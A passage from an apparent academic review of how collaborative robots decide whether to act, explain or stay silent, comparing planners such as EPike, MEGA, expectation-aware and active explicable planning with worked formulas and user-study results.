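A designer could add a probability *q* that the fire gets out of control during the explanation. Explaining first would then score 0.9(1 − *q*), and covering the pan immediately would score *s*. If *s* were 0.5, the robot would act first whenever *q* was above about 0.44. If *s* were 0, it would explain first at every value of *q* below 1. At *q* = 1, when the delay is certain to cause disaster, both options would score 0 and the robot would do neither. The designer therefore has to change the zero score or let the robot override it, as well as model the danger more accurately.

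Aviation has such an exception. Under the US federal regulations in the eCFR, pilots in controlled airspace must normally follow air traffic control's instructions. In an emergency, or when the aircraft's collision-avoidance system issues an instruction to manoeuvre, they may deviate first but must notify the controller as soon as possible. The regulations allow this even though an unexpected turn can matter a lot, since the controller may be directing other aircraft nearby on the assumption that the pilot will follow the original instruction.

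*Fly the Aircraft First*, a safety notice from the US Federal Aviation Administration, reminds pilots that keeping control of the aircraft may mean replying late to air traffic controllers, or not at all. It cites accident data suggesting that pilots distracted by less essential tasks can lose control and crash.

Emergency medicine has borrowed the same order of priorities. NAEMSP's *Aviation Concepts for Emergency Medicine and EMS* advises clinicians to stabilise a deteriorating patient, decide on the next steps and then tell the team the plan. In one example, a clinician who finds a patient breathing too slowly and shallowly first positions the airway, starts ventilation with a bag and mask, and checks circulation.

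These are rules and professional advice, not experiments that compare explaining before with explaining after. Pilots and controllers also train for emergencies, so a controller who sees a sudden turn can already guess the likely reason. A cook may never have seen her robot lunge across the kitchen, and she might step into its path or try to stop it. A shout of "fire!" as the robot moves might help more than silence or a full explanation. EPike chooses one action at a time and cannot plan to speak and move together.

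The aviation rule also requires the pilot to report afterwards. EPike would not reliably explain itself afterwards if a designer only switched off the zero in emergencies. Once the robot has covered the pan, the cook in its model has worked out where the lid was. The real cook may think that the robot found a different lid, or have no idea what happened. EPike would detect no misunderstanding to correct, so the designer would have to require an explanation after any action taken under the exception.

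The exception also needs a clear trigger, or the robot could treat any situation where explaining first is inconvenient as an emergency. For pilots, one trigger is a specific instruction from the collision-avoidance system. A kitchen robot could use a smoke alarm or a temperature limit at the hob, and the cook could learn these triggers in advance.

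## Softer penalties, and plans that let actions do the explaining

An emergency trigger lets the robot surprise its teammate on rare occasions, but surprising actions otherwise still score zero. Other planners assign surprise a penalty that the robot can compare with the penalty for a detour or a long explanation. Some researchers treat a teammate's change of mind as a benefit, because it can save the robot from having to send a message.

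### Doing what the observer expects

Suppose someone asks a robot to darken a bright room. It could adjust the blinds, switch off the lights or stand in front of the window. Standing at the window may use the least battery, but few people would expect it. The example comes from Zhang, Sreedharan and colleagues, in *Plan Explicability and Predictability for Robot Task Planning*, whose first author is Yu Zhang, not the Yuening Zhang who worked on EPike. They call a plan explicable if it is close to the plan an observer expects. Their planner looks for the plan π with the lowest value of

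cost(π) + α × dist(π, π′)

Here π′ is the plan the observer expects, dist measures how far the two plans differ, and α sets how much that difference matters.

In a variant of the mug case, suppose the glass is within reach but behind a stack of plates. Fetching the mug costs 2, and moving the plates and fetching the glass costs 6. If the distance from the expected plan is 1 for the mug and 0 for the glass, the totals are 2 + α and 6, so the robot fetches the glass only if α is above 4. EPike ignores the effort of physical steps, so it would move the plates, however long that took, to avoid a one-sentence explanation of the mug.

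A robot rarely knows exactly which plan a person expects. Zhang and colleagues therefore asked people to go through plans one action at a time and label each action with the task it seemed to serve, or leave it blank if they saw no purpose. A plan's explicability is the share of its actions that get a label. A model trained on these examples predicts how people would label a new plan.

In the main test, a robot built towers from blocks that looked alike, although some were heavier and took more effort to lift. Its least-effort plan sometimes included extra steps to avoid lifting a heavy block, which looked odd to anyone who couldn't tell the blocks apart. Thirteen people watched recordings of eight problems, each solved once with an explicable plan and once with the least-effort plan. They saw a purpose in 97.3% of the actions in the explicable plans and 77.8% of those in the least-effort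 plans. On a 10-point scale for comprehensibility, they rated the explicable plans 9.65 and the least-effort plans 6.92. The researchers had picked problems where the least-effort plan was likely to puzzle people, so the difference would probably be smaller in everyday use.

Expected behaviour can also be less efficient. In a separate simulation, a planner that favoured plans whose next task was easy to predict needed about 6.5% more steps on average, by the published figures, though the paper rounds this to about 10%. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (2018) notes that expected plans may be impractical or even impossible for the robot. In the original mug case, no expected plan exists because the glass is out of reach.

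### Trading explanations against detours

In model reconciliation, the robot keeps its plan and corrects the observer's model of the task until the plan makes sense to her. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) describes the original method as a search through the differences between the robot's model and the observer's. The search stops when it finds an explanation, which is a set of corrections that would make the observer agree about some property of the plan, usually that it is the best one available.

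This can require more explaining than EPike does. EPike only has to make a step look feasible, so the robot only has to tell the person that the mug is usable. If she also has to agree that the mug is the best choice, and she thinks the glass is easier to fetch, the robot also has to tell her that the glass is out of reach.

Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, in *Balancing Explicability and Explanations for Human-Aware Planning*, combined the two approaches in a 2019 planner called MEGA. It chooses a plan π and an explanation E together. The plan must work in the robot's model, and it must be the best plan in the observer's model once she has heard the explanation. Among the pairs that qualify, MEGA picks the one with the lowest value of

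|E| + α × (C(π) − C\*)

|E| is the number of corrections in the explanation, C(π) is the cost of the plan to the robot, and C\* is the cost of its cheapest plan. Raising α in this formula has the opposite effect to raising it in explicable planning. A high value makes the robot keep to its cheapest plan and explain more, and a low value makes it accept a costlier plan to explain less.

In the paper's main example, a robot has to photograph part of a collapsed building, and its commander has an old map. The route she expects is blocked. The shortest route goes through a gap opened by the collapse, but the robot would have to make three corrections to her map to justify it. It could instead clear some rubble and take a corridor she knows about, which needs only one correction.

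The published averages show how α changes the choice. The robot's cheapest plans cost 5.5 and needed 2.5 corrections, balanced plans cost 8.5 and needed one, and fully expected plans cost 16 and needed none. If these were three options for a single task, their scores would be as follows, with the lowest score winning:

| Plan | α = 0.1 | α = 0.3 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapest for the robot | 2.50 | 2.50 | 2.50 |
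| Balanced | 1.30 | 1.90 | 4.00 |
| Fully expected | 1.05 | 3.15 | 10.50 |

The robot would take the expected plan when α is below about 0.13, the balanced plan between 0.13 and 0.5, and its own optimal plan above 0.5. These thresholds are only illustrative because the averages come from different sets of problems. An earlier version of the paper, *Balancing Explicability and Explanations* (2017), suggests that robots with little bandwidth, such as a Mars rover, should prefer expected plans. Even with α at zero, MEGA still produces an explanation when one is needed. In the original mug case, it would look for the shortest explanation that works.

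The search doesn't depend on α, so a designer can change the weight afterwards without searching again. But the search can be slow. When the two models differed in two places, a faster, approximate version of MEGA took between 1 and 45 seconds on the test problems. With ten differences, it took between 53 seconds and 93 minutes.

In the user study, 27 people played the commander. Each saw 12 maps with a plan drawn on them and judged whether the plan was the best one. A correct answer added 50 points, a wrong one subtracted 20, and asking for an explanation subtracted 5. People asked for fewer explanations when the plan was the best one on their own map, but they still asked roughly a third of the time. When the plan looked poor on their map, they did not ask 20% to 25% of the time. The evidence for this comparison is limited because it comes from 54 responses, including 13 to expected plans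 and 12 to balanced ones.

These commanders only watched. Chakraborti and colleagues deliberately left the human's own actions out of the model, so the formula has no term for what she might do next. It would add a penalty for each correction the robot made to her beliefs about the mug, but none if she poured the juice because the robot hadn't corrected her.

### Letting expectations change along the way

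Both formulas judge a whole plan against one fixed set of expectations. But a person who has just seen the robot use the mug will not be puzzled when it uses the mug again. Hanni and Zhang (2021), in *Generating Active Explicable Plans in Human-Robot Teaming*, allow for this by choosing the plan with the highest value of

E(π) − γ × c(π)

The cost of the plan is c(π), and γ is its weight. E(π) is the average, over all the steps, of the probability that the observer expected that step, given everything she had seen by then:

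E(π) = (1/*T*) Σ*ₜ* Σ*ₘ* P(*aₜ* | *m*) × *bₜ*(*m*)

*T* is the number of steps, and *bₜ*(*m*) is the probability at step *t* that the observer has model *m* of the robot. P(*aₜ* | *m*) is the probability that someone with that model expects action *aₜ* next. After each action, the planner updates the probabilities of the models.

Averaging makes a single surprise matter less in a longer plan. If the observer gives the first step a probability of 0 and every other step a probability of 1, a two-step plan scores 0.5 and a ten-step plan scores 0.9. In EPike, by contrast, the zero leaves the surprising option with no value, however many ordinary steps follow it.

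Hanni and Zhang tested the idea with a taxi that had to bring four guests to a convention centre, where distant guests paid double. The researchers led 60 online participants to believe that traffic was light when it was heavy, then showed each participant one of three schedules, stop by stop.

| Schedule | Payoff | E(π) | Score with γ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most profitable | 5.2 | 0.123 | 0.175 |
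| Most expected | −2.4 | 0.161 | 0.137 |
| Active explicable | 4.2 | 0.143 | 0.185 |

The last column treats payoff as negative cost. On these figures, the active explicable schedule scores best for any γ between about 0.003 and 0.02. It collects one distant guest and then three nearby ones, and people who watched it came to believe that traffic was heavy. The most profitable schedule switches between near and distant guests, and people who watched it made mixed guesses about the traffic.

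The most expected schedule collected only distant guests and left viewers believing that traffic was light. A robot that always does what people expect can reinforce their mistaken beliefs, which matters if they later make a decision that depends on the truth. Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024) add in *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* that an agent can use the same model of a person's expectations to deceive her.

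Participants also reported less workload with the active explicable schedule than with the most profitable one (p = 0.016). The evidence for a difference from the most expected schedule was weaker (p = 0.064). Participants probably found it easier than usual to learn from the taxi's behaviour, because they were told that the taxi had traffic information and were asked about the traffic after every stop.

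### Actions that explain the rest of the plan

If watching a taxi can correct someone's view of the traffic, the correction need not count as a cost. People often demonstrate a skill instead of describing it first. Sreedharan, Chakraborti and colleagues (2019), in *Expectation-Aware Planning*, built a planner that does the same. It looks for the cheapest combination of physical steps and explanations, with the total

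C(physical steps) + C(explanations)

as its objective. As in MEGA, the plan must be the best one in the observer's updated model. The new feature is that a physical step can also update that model, at no extra charge. The paper calls the results self-explaining plans, because some of their actions help the observer to understand the others.

The example is another robot in a damaged building, with three mistakes in its commander's map. She thinks that one passage on the robot's shortest route is blocked, that a passage on the route she expects is clear, and that a certain door is locked. Most steps cost 10, and going through the door costs 20. The shortest route costs 80 and needs two explanations. The route through the door costs 100 but needs only one, because she can see for herself that the door opens. If each explanation costs *c*, the totals are

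80 + 2*c* for the shortest route, and 100 + *c* for the door.

The robot therefore takes the door when an explanation costs more than 20. Sreedharan and colleagues ran the example with *c* at 1, which gave the shortest route, and at 100, which gave the door. They also tried penalizing plans that did not look like the best one, instead of ruling them out. The robot then took the door and explained nothing, leaving the commander to wonder why it had not used the passage she thought was clear.

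The planner would still rule out picking up the mug without a word, as EPike does. The planner uses a step only if the robot can take it and the observer believes, by that point in the plan, that the robot can take it. The commander believes that the robot can try the door, although she expects it to stay shut. In the mug case, the person believes that the robot cannot use the mug at all, so the silent pick-up fails the second condition.

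It would allow an intermediate step that she considers possible and that shows her the truth. The robot could turn the mug to show her the mended handle, then pick the mug up. EPike cannot find this solution, because in its model an action shows only that the agent thought the action feasible. A designer could add such steps to EPike by specifying what each one lets the person see.

Expectation-aware planning also needs experts or simple rules to specify what an observer will infer from each action, and it assumes that the robot knows exactly what the observer believes. Sreedharan and colleagues ran no new user study and relied on earlier ones for the separate parts. In their speed tests, the new planner solved 39 of 75 problems, while a search of the kind MEGA uses solved 22.

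### Relying on a partner to draw the right conclusion

The commander only watches, so she can misread the robot without spoiling the plan. In implicit coordination, a partner has to understand an action well enough to take the next step herself. Bolander's *A Gentle Introduction to Epistemic Planning* (2017) describes agents that share a goal but are not allowed to negotiate in advance, so they coordinate only through announcements and by observing one another. In one example, a father tells an employee that he wants to have a birthday present. The employee knows which post office it is at and can tell him, so the father can plan the rest of the trip himself.

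The method has no score for surprise. Instead, each plan must pass the test that exposed the flaw in Anne's first plan for lending Bob her apartment. In symbols, his step of taking the key counts only if

(*s*ᴬⁿⁿᵉ)ᴮᵒᵇ ⊗ *take* ⊨ *h*

The left side starts from the situation *s* as Anne thinks Bob sees it and applies the action of taking the key. The condition holds if Bob is then sure to have the key (*h*).

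Engesser and colleagues point out that a purely physical action can suggest what a teammate should do next, just as Anne's phone call to Bob does. Suppose the person in the kitchen is unsure whether a mug is the one that somebody broke. When the robot picks it up, she learns that it is usable and knows that coffee will complete the drink. This plan takes two steps, and an announcement would add a third.

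EPike would do the same here, because its test does not count the pick-up as a surprise to someone who is undecided. The two methods could disagree only about someone who is mistaken, and Engesser and colleagues' logic cannot represent a false belief. Implicit coordination therefore supports letting an action inform a partner who is unsure, but it provides no evidence about a partner who is mistaken.

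Research on robot motion has a similar focus on uncertainty. A robot can make its destination obvious by exaggerating its path, which researchers call legible motion. Lo, Short and Thomaz (2020), in *Planning with Partner Uncertainty Modeling for Efficient Information Revealing in Teamwork*, write the usual objective for a path ξ as

H(ξ) × f(*t*) − λ × C(ξ)

H is how much the path reveals about the goal, f gives more weight to revealing it early, C is the cost of the path, and λ is the weight on that cost. The robot earns credit for being informative even if its partner already knows the goal or has no use for it. Lo and colleagues drop that credit and choose the action *a* with the highest value of

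E[R(*s*, *a*, *a*′)] + E[V(*s*′)]

R is the team's reward for this step, given the partner's likely action *a*′, and V is the value of everything that follows. The robot calculates both from its estimate of the partner's beliefs, and information increases them only if it improves her actions.

For example, suppose a swerve towards the right doorway adds one second to the robot's trip, and a partner who doesn't know the destination would otherwise hesitate for three. If *p* is the probability that she doesn't know, the swerve is worthwhile when 3*p* exceeds 1, or when *p* is above a third. Lo and colleagues imagine a robot in the kitchen fetching sugar, which knows its partner will soon be looking for the salt. It takes both out of the cupboard and leaves the salt where she can see it.

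They tested the method by having people walk with a robot to a destination that only the robot knew. Each person tried both the new method and legible motion. The new method scored at least as well as legible motion on all 18 questionnaire items, and people found it more natural and easier to predict. The walkers didn't know where they were going, but they also had no firm belief about the destination for the robot to overturn.

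### Teams that cannot talk

Two papers from the University of Virginia deal with robots that cannot communicate, perhaps because of jamming or distance. These robots cannot explain an action first, so they have to act and rely on being understood.

Bramblett, Reasoner and Bezzo (2025), in *Implicit Coordination using Active Epistemic Inference for Multi-Robot Systems*, have robots divide up tasks by watching each other move. Each robot chooses the movement that it expects to give the lowest value of

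F = H[*q*] + D[*q* ‖ P]

Here *q* is the robot's set of probabilities for the possible ways of allocating the tasks, and H measures the uncertainty in *q*. D measures how far *q* is from the probabilities that the observations support. If three allocations are equally likely, H is 1.58 bits. If an exaggerated turn towards one task then raises one allocation to 80% and lowers the others to 10% each, H falls to 0.92 bits.

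The robots also consider how their movements look to the others. Without this, two robots in one simulation misread each other and settled on the same task. Higher-order reasoning, in which each robot also considers what the others believe about it, produced more successes in simulated teams of two to five robots. With 20 to 45 tasks to complete, it made little difference to pairs but clearly helped teams of four or more, so the result may not apply to one person working with one robot.

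*Higher Order Reasoning for Collaborative Communicationless Mobile Robot Operations* (Reasoner and Bezzo, 2026) describes robots that surprise each other on purpose. The team is searching for a task that needs all of them, and each robot predicts where the others should be. If a robot sees a teammate far from its predicted place, it concludes that the teammate has probably found something and starts searching in the direction away from the sighting. A robot that has found the task can use this rule to "fetch" a teammate by appearing on the side opposite the task, which makes the teammate turn round and head towards the task.

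The objective is to minimise the expected value of max(*T₁*, …, *Tₙ*), where *Tᵢ* is the time robot *i* is expected to finish, so the result depends only on the slowest robot. If two teammates would find the task unaided after 300 and 500 seconds, waiting takes 500 seconds. If the finder can fetch the slower one in 350 seconds, the time falls to 350.

The method was at least as fast as a simpler one in 93.3% of 600 simulated trials. Under the simpler method, robots predicted where their teammates were but did not reason about what those teammates believed. When a robot decided to fetch, the team saved 169 seconds on average, or 20.8%. In one laboratory run, three small robots finished in 115 seconds instead of 199.

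The surprise works because every robot runs the same program and reacts to an unexpected sighting in the same way. A person, by contrast, might follow a robot seen where it shouldn't be, ignore it or assume it had broken down. But even among robots, one that takes the direct route may come into view on the wrong side and send its teammate away from the task, so the planner also has to control where and when the teammate sees it.

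### Which approach suits which team

The table compares these methods with EPike. The entries on wrong readings are judgements based on the examples, not measured results.

| Method | Role of the teammate | Can the robot talk? | Does the action have one clear reading? | Cost of a wrong reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicable planning | Observer | Not required | Usually, because it is expected | Puzzlement |
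| MEGA | Observer | Yes, at a price | An explanation settles it | Puzzlement or an extra question |
| Active explicable planning | Observer | Not required | It becomes clearer over several steps | A false belief for a while |
| Expectation-aware planning | Observer | Yes, at a price | Only if the designer has predicted the inference correctly | Later steps make no sense |
| Implicit coordination | Partner | If the task includes messages | It must, for the next step to follow | The task stalls or fails |
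| Information-revealing motion | Partner | Not in the walking test | Mostly, with few destinations | A pause or a wrong turn |
| Robots without communication | Partner, also a robot | No | Yes, by a shared rule | A longer search |
| EPike | Partner | Yes | Only if the robot has her ranking right | A failed task |

Explicable planning suits a supervisor who has her own work to do besides watching the robot, as long as detours are short. If they are long, MEGA suits her better. Active explicable planning suits someone who watches the same robot for long enough to learn from it. Expectation-aware planning makes more sense when the robot's radio link is poor but its camera feed still reaches the supervisor, because she can see a door open without reading a message about it.

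With a partner, the decision depends mostly on the last two columns. Suppose she reads an unexplained action correctly with probability *r*, a wrong reading costs *L* seconds, and explaining costs *m* seconds. Acting without an explanation is better on average when

(1 − *r*) × *L* < *m*

For a guide robot in a corridor, a wrong reading might cause a three-second pause, and an explanation might also take three seconds. The robot should then act without explaining unless the person is certain to misread its movement. In the mug case, an explanation also takes about three seconds, but a wrong reading leaves the person with juice and no glass to put it in. If making a new drink takes five minutes, skipping the explanation saves time on average only when the person reads the action correctly more than 99% of the time. No study of these methods has measured how often people correctly interpret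 an action that contradicts what they believe, so a designer has no grounds for assuming a rate that high.

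## Choosing what to say and when to say it

When a robot cannot rely on its partner to interpret an action correctly, it has to speak, so it must decide what to say and when. EPike chooses both in the same search that it uses to choose actions, but it allows only a few kinds of sentence.

### What EPike can put into an explanation

An explanation states whether the task contains a particular constraint, or what somebody believes about that. Zhang and Williams require its content φ to fit the pattern

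φ ::= in(*c*) | ¬φ | B*ₐ*φ

The notation in(*c*) means that the task contains constraint *c*, ¬ means "not", and B*ₐ*φ means that agent *a* believes φ. The robot can say "juice needs a glass", "nothing rules out the mug" or "you think something rules out the mug". It cannot say "if I think the mug is usable, so do you", because the pattern cannot link two beliefs with "if".

"We have to make coffee" is a consequence of the constraints, so the robot looks instead for a constraint *c* that leads to this conclusion, *C*, when the listener adds it to what she already accepts, *T*:

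*T* ∪ {*c*} ⊨ *C*

Suppose the person knows the matching rule but not that the glass is out of reach. Once she learns this, she can work out that the drink must be coffee.

In the mug case, the robot has to correct the person's false belief that a constraint rules out the mug. If it only adds another constraint, by telling her that the glass is out of reach, she may conclude that no drink is possible. But EPike's two-world model gives "the glass is out of reach" and "the mug is usable" the same score, 0.9, because each is false in World 2 and leaves her with World 1. A designer can expose the difference by adding a world in which neither container is usable and ranking it above World 1. The first sentence then leads her to believe in that world, while the second rules it out.

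EPike also requires explanations to be sincere, meaning that the robot must believe what it says. An explanation works in the model because the listener discards every world in which the robot would not believe it, and she could discard none if robots could lie. A sincere statement can still be false, as when a robot with a poor camera says that a cracked mug is intact. The robot's choice of what to say can also mislead even when the statement is sincere and true, as with "the glass is out of reach."

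Stating a reason also does more than announcing an intention. In the original drink task, if the robot announces coffee, it saves this drink, but the person still doesn't know the matching rule and may make the same mistake with the next one. If the robot states the rule instead, she drops the false belief and can still choose juice.

### Which false beliefs are worth correcting

People have many false beliefs that a robot could correct. In Bolander and Grosinger's example, Hanna doesn't know that her sugar dispenser holds salt, and she thinks the car behind her house is red when it is blue. If she is about to sweeten her coffee, her robot, Rob, should tell her about the salt, but may never have a reason to mention the car.

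Bolander and Grosinger define a *relevant announcement* to capture this difference. A statement φ is relevant for person *i*, given the actions *a₁* to *aₙ* that are about to happen, if the present situation satisfies

¬U ∧ [*a₁*; …; *aₙ*](U ∧ E*ᵢ*¬U) ∧ [⇑(*i*, φ); *a₁*; …; *aₙ*](U → E*ᵢ*U)

U describes the situations to avoid, and E*ᵢ* means "person *i* expects". The square brackets mean "after these actions", and ⇑(*i*, φ) is the action of telling person *i* that φ is true. In words, the formula sets three conditions:

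- Nothing is wrong now.
- The coming actions will lead to something bad, although the person expects them to turn out well.
- If someone first told her φ, she would expect any bad outcome that those actions still led to.

In the example, U is Hanna's disgust, and the actions are pouring from the dispenser and taking a sip. She isn't disgusted now and expects the sip to delight her, but it will disgust her. If Rob first tells her that the dispenser contains salt, she will expect the same actions to end in disgust. She can then drink the coffee plain or look for sugar elsewhere. Rob could also just tell her that the dispenser doesn't contain sugar, which would work equally well.

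The third condition can hold even if Hanna has no better option. If the only coffee in the house already had salt in it, telling her so would correct her expectation but would not get her a better drink.

Whether the announcement is relevant also depends on when Rob makes it:

| When Rob says "it's salt" | Relevant? | What Hanna can still avoid |
|---|---|---|
| Before she pours | Yes | Spoiling the coffee and tasting it |
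| After she pours, before she sips | Yes | Tasting it |
| After she sips | No | Nothing, and she already knows it is salt |

The right thing to say can also depend on when Rob says it. After she has poured, Rob could say "your coffee isn't sweet", but saying this before she pours would not help because she would learn nothing about the dispenser.

### Finding a relevant announcement

Bolander and Grosinger prove that a program can decide whether a relevant announcement exists, and find one if it does, in time polynomial in the size of the updated model and the length of U. The updated model is the result of applying all the coming actions. It can be much larger than the robot's starting model, so the method may still be slow for a long sequence of actions. The proof covers only bad outcomes described by plain facts, such as a burn, and not those that depend on what someone believes.

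The announcement constructed in the proof rules out every world in which Hanna could expect the actions to turn out well. In the salt example there is only one such world, so the announcement is "it is not the case that the dispenser contains sugar and no salt".

Finding the shortest relevant announcement is NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast in every case. Gervasio and colleagues want explanations to be succinct as well as timely, so a practical system needs a shortcut. It could first test single facts and their negations, which would quickly find "it's salt", and use the slower method only if none of them worked.

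### Preventing harm or preventing surprise

In the mug case, the robot speaks under both Bolander and Grosinger's criterion and EPike's. The person is about to take the juice and expects the drink to succeed. Hearing that the mug is usable and the glass is out of reach would correct that expectation.

The two criteria lead to different decisions if the person is waiting for the robot to move first. Suppose the robot predicts that it will pick up the mug, she will work out why, and she will make coffee. Nothing bad happens, so no announcement is relevant and the robot can stay silent. EPike would explain first, because the pick-up would surprise her.

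If a mug has just come out of a hot dishwasher and the person thinks it is cool, she may burn her hand and still make the coffee. EPike's score depends only on whether the plan succeeds, so the robot would have no reason to warn her unless it also counted burns as undesirable.

Bolander and Grosinger's criterion interrupts people less over harmless surprises, but it needs a list of everything the robot should prevent. It also takes the upcoming actions as given, whereas EPike predicts them by searching. A designer who considers surprise harmful could add it to U, but the efficiency proof would no longer apply because surprise depends on belief.

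### The risk of speaking too early

Earlier warnings leave more time to change course, but Bolander and Grosinger give two reasons to hold back. The first is that the robot may be wrong about the future. If Hanna gets up to go to the toilet rather than to make coffee, she won't care what is in the dispenser. The further ahead the robot looks, the more often it will make this kind of mistake.

The second reason is that she may be busy. If she is on the phone, news about the salt can wait until she hangs up. If she needs to take insulin, Rob should probably interrupt the call. Bolander and Grosinger mention hospital delivery robots that annoyed people with constant announcements.

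A longer example shows how timing matters. Hanna may go hiking or stay at home, and she doesn't know that her backpack has a hole. At first the hole matters only if she hikes, so Rob waits. Her raincoat then falls out without her noticing. When she picks up the backpack, Rob knows she is going hiking. This is the best moment to tell her, because she can still mend the hole and put the coat back. If he waits until she is on the mountain, she can avoid getting wet only by going home, and once she has reached for the coat in the rain, it is too late to tell her.

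If Hanna stays at home, she reads on her tablet until its battery runs out. She did not expect this, but Rob has no relevant announcement to make, because the definition covers only statements about present facts and Hanna already knows that the tablet is charged. Her mistake is about what reading will do to the battery. Bolander and Grosinger leave warnings such as "the battery will run out" to future work.

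A simple calculation shows how the two reasons interact. Suppose an interruption costs *i* seconds, making a new cup of coffee costs *r* seconds, and Hanna will use the dispenser with probability *p*. Rob can speak now, or wait and speak only if she pours. Speaking now is better on average when

*i* < *p* × (*i* + *r*), or equivalently *p* > *i* / (*i* + *r*)

If an interruption takes 5 seconds and a new cup takes two minutes, Rob should speak now when *p* is above 4%. If interrupting a phone call is as bad as losing a minute, the threshold rises to a third. The calculation assumes that Rob can always stop her before she sips, and that interrupting her later is as bad as interrupting her now.

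EPike does not make such a calculation. It chooses acting over waiting when their scores are equal, so it tends to speak as soon as its search finds a problem. It searches only three steps ahead, so it can't warn about anything later than that. If the person in the mug case were on the phone, EPike would still predict that she would reach for the juice immediately, and it would interrupt the call. A designer would have to specify in the model that she won't start on the drink until she hangs up.

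### Changing the world to fit the belief

A robot can sometimes deal with a person's false belief by making it true instead of correcting it. In *Resolving Misconceptions about the Plans of Agents via Theory of Mind*, Bob needs a medical kit and thinks it is in room A, but Alice, a robot, knows it is in room B. She can tell him that the kit is not in room A, which takes one step, or she can go to room B, pick up the kit, carry it to room A and put it down, which takes four. If she moves the kit, Bob's plan works, and he may never learn that he was wrong.

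The software looks for a sequence of actions after which Alice believes that she and Bob agree about whether his plan will work. If V stands for "the plan will work", A for Alice and B for Bob, the goal is

(B*ᴀ*V ∧ B*ᴀ*B*ʙ*V) ∨ (B*ᴀ*¬V ∧ B*ᴀ*B*ʙ*¬V)

Agreement alone is a poor goal. In the mug case, the robot plans to use the mug and the person thinks that plan will fail. The robot could reach agreement by smashing the mug, because both would then expect the plan to fail. Shvo and colleagues therefore let the designer add constraints, for example that the person's belief must change to match the robot's.

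Agreement also doesn't ensure that Bob knows what to do next. If Alice tells him only that the kit is not in room A, he knows that his plan will fail but not where to look. Telling him that the kit is in room B would be more useful.

Moving the kit also means that a colleague who knew it was in room B will now go to the wrong place. Shvo and colleagues note that fixing one person's plan can upset another's, and that a designer can add a constraint to prevent this. In the kitchen, if there were a clean glass in the dishwasher, the robot could take it out and let the person pour her juice as planned. She would still believe that the mug was useless, but that would matter only if somebody later needed the mug.

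Across nine sets of test problems, the software chose to communicate in 74% of cases where both methods were available. This figure reflects how Shvo and colleagues set up the problems, because the planner looked for the shortest solution, and telling someone a fact usually took one action while moving things took several. In a real building, Alice might be able to move a kit next to her faster than she could reach Bob by radio.

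The software can also correct beliefs about beliefs, but it slows down quickly as the levels of belief increase. In the search-and-rescue problems, it took about two seconds on average when Alice reasoned about what Bob believed or what Mary thought Bob believed. With five levels of belief, it took about 26 minutes, which is too long for a warning during a task.

Forty people then joined an imaginary emergency team with a virtual assistant in an online study. The researchers first gave them false information, such as the wrong location for a supply tent. None made a workable plan before the assistant corrected the mistake, and all 40 did afterwards. In a second scenario, the share who correctly predicted a teammate's plan rose from 5% to 95%. These results show that people can use the messages, but the task made success likely because participants lacked exactly the facts the assistant supplied.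 The assistant could only talk, so the study doesn't compare correcting a belief with changing the world.

### Saying the most informative part first

Sometimes the listener has no particular false belief and simply doesn't know what the robot is doing. Persiani and Hellström (2022), in *Informative Communication of Robot Plans*, ask which steps of a plan the robot should mention first. They choose the statement *o* that most increases the probability the listener gives to the robot's actual plan π and the beliefs and goal behind it, *b*:

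gain(*o*) = log P(π, *b* | *o*) − log P(π, *b*)

P is the robot's estimate of the listener's probabilities. Suppose she considers four plans of equal length equally likely, and all of them start in the central corridor. Telling her that the robot will go to the corridor gains 0 bits. Mentioning a step found in only two of the plans gains 1 bit, and mentioning one found only in the real plan gains 2. Mentioning a step that is not in the plan has a gain of minus infinity, so the scoring rules out false statements about the plan, whereas EPike needs a separate rule for that.

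Persiani and Hellström tested the method with 10 people, who imagined meeting a robot in a warehouse and asking for its plan. The robot had to collect two objects and leave by one of three doors. Participants read its steps one at a time and tried to guess its goal from three options. A typical description in plan order began with the robot going to the central corridor, while the informative order began with the objects it would pick up and the door it would use.

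With the informative order, 85% of participants' guesses were correct after a fifth of the plan, or about two steps. Participants needed about half the plan to do as well when the robot described it backwards, and almost all of it when the robot described it in order. The backwards order worked better than plan order because the steps that reveal the goal tend to come last.

The sample was small, and guessing a goal from a list is easier than coordinating with a robot. Persiani and Hellström's method also assumes that the listener knows how the robot makes plans, and it selects steps to communicate rather than reasons. In the mug case, its most informative message would probably be "I will take the mug", which EPike treats as an intent announcement and scores as zero. The method suits a passer-by who wonders what a robot is trying to do, but a partner who thinks the mug is broken needs to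 hear why the robot plans to use it. The people in the kitchen survey likewise had little use for a bare goal or action.

### Explaining before or after a failure

The best direct comparison of early and late explanations is by LeMasurier, Gautam and colleagues (2024), in *Reactive or Proactive?*. In their videos, a robot had to pick up a screw and put it in a tray called a caddy, as part of a kit of gearbox parts. An experimenter caused problems by emptying the screw bin, moving it, or putting the caddy out of reach. The analysis included 186 participants. Each watched three videos, one for each of these versions of the robot:

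- The *baseline* robot failed and then said only that it could not complete its task.
- The *reactive* robot failed and then named the action that had gone wrong, as in "I could not pick screw because I was not able to detect screw".
- The *proactive* robot checked its assumptions as it worked. When one turned out to be false, it named the problem and said which part of the task it would be unable to do.

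Participants rated each robot on scales from 1 to 7. The paper reports means and standard deviations but no standardised effect sizes, so the last column of the table gives one, calculated as the difference between the proactive and reactive means divided by their pooled standard deviation.

| Rating | Baseline | Reactive | Proactive | Effect size, proactive against reactive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
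| Intelligence | 3.57 | 4.12 | 4.55 | 0.35 |
| Trust | 3.66 | 4.08 | 4.47 | 0.35 |
| The explanation helped me understand the failure | 2.41 | 4.85 | 5.91 | 0.72 |
| The robot explained at an appropriate time | 3.76 | 4.35 | 5.52 | 0.75 |
| The robot should have explained sooner | 4.71 | 4.91 | 3.74 | −0.64 |

By the usual rule of thumb, an effect size of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large, so the early explanation had a fairly large effect on ratings of understanding and timing and a smaller one on trust. When asked which explanation they preferred, 127 people chose the proactive one, 49 the reactive one and 7 the baseline.

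The robots' messages differed in content as well as timing, so the study cannot show how much of this came from speaking earlier. The proactive robot gave the cause of the problem, while the reactive robot gave only the action that failed. The timing ratings suggest that content mattered, because participants rated the reactive robot's timing as more appropriate than the baseline robot's (p = 0.0048), even though both spoke at the same point.

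The content of the explanation affected what people understood. When the screw bin was empty, 63% of participants identified the cause after the proactive explanation and 38% after the reactive one. In the reactive explanation, the robot truthfully reported that it could not detect a screw, but more than half of those who heard it thought that the bin contained screws and the robot had failed to see them.

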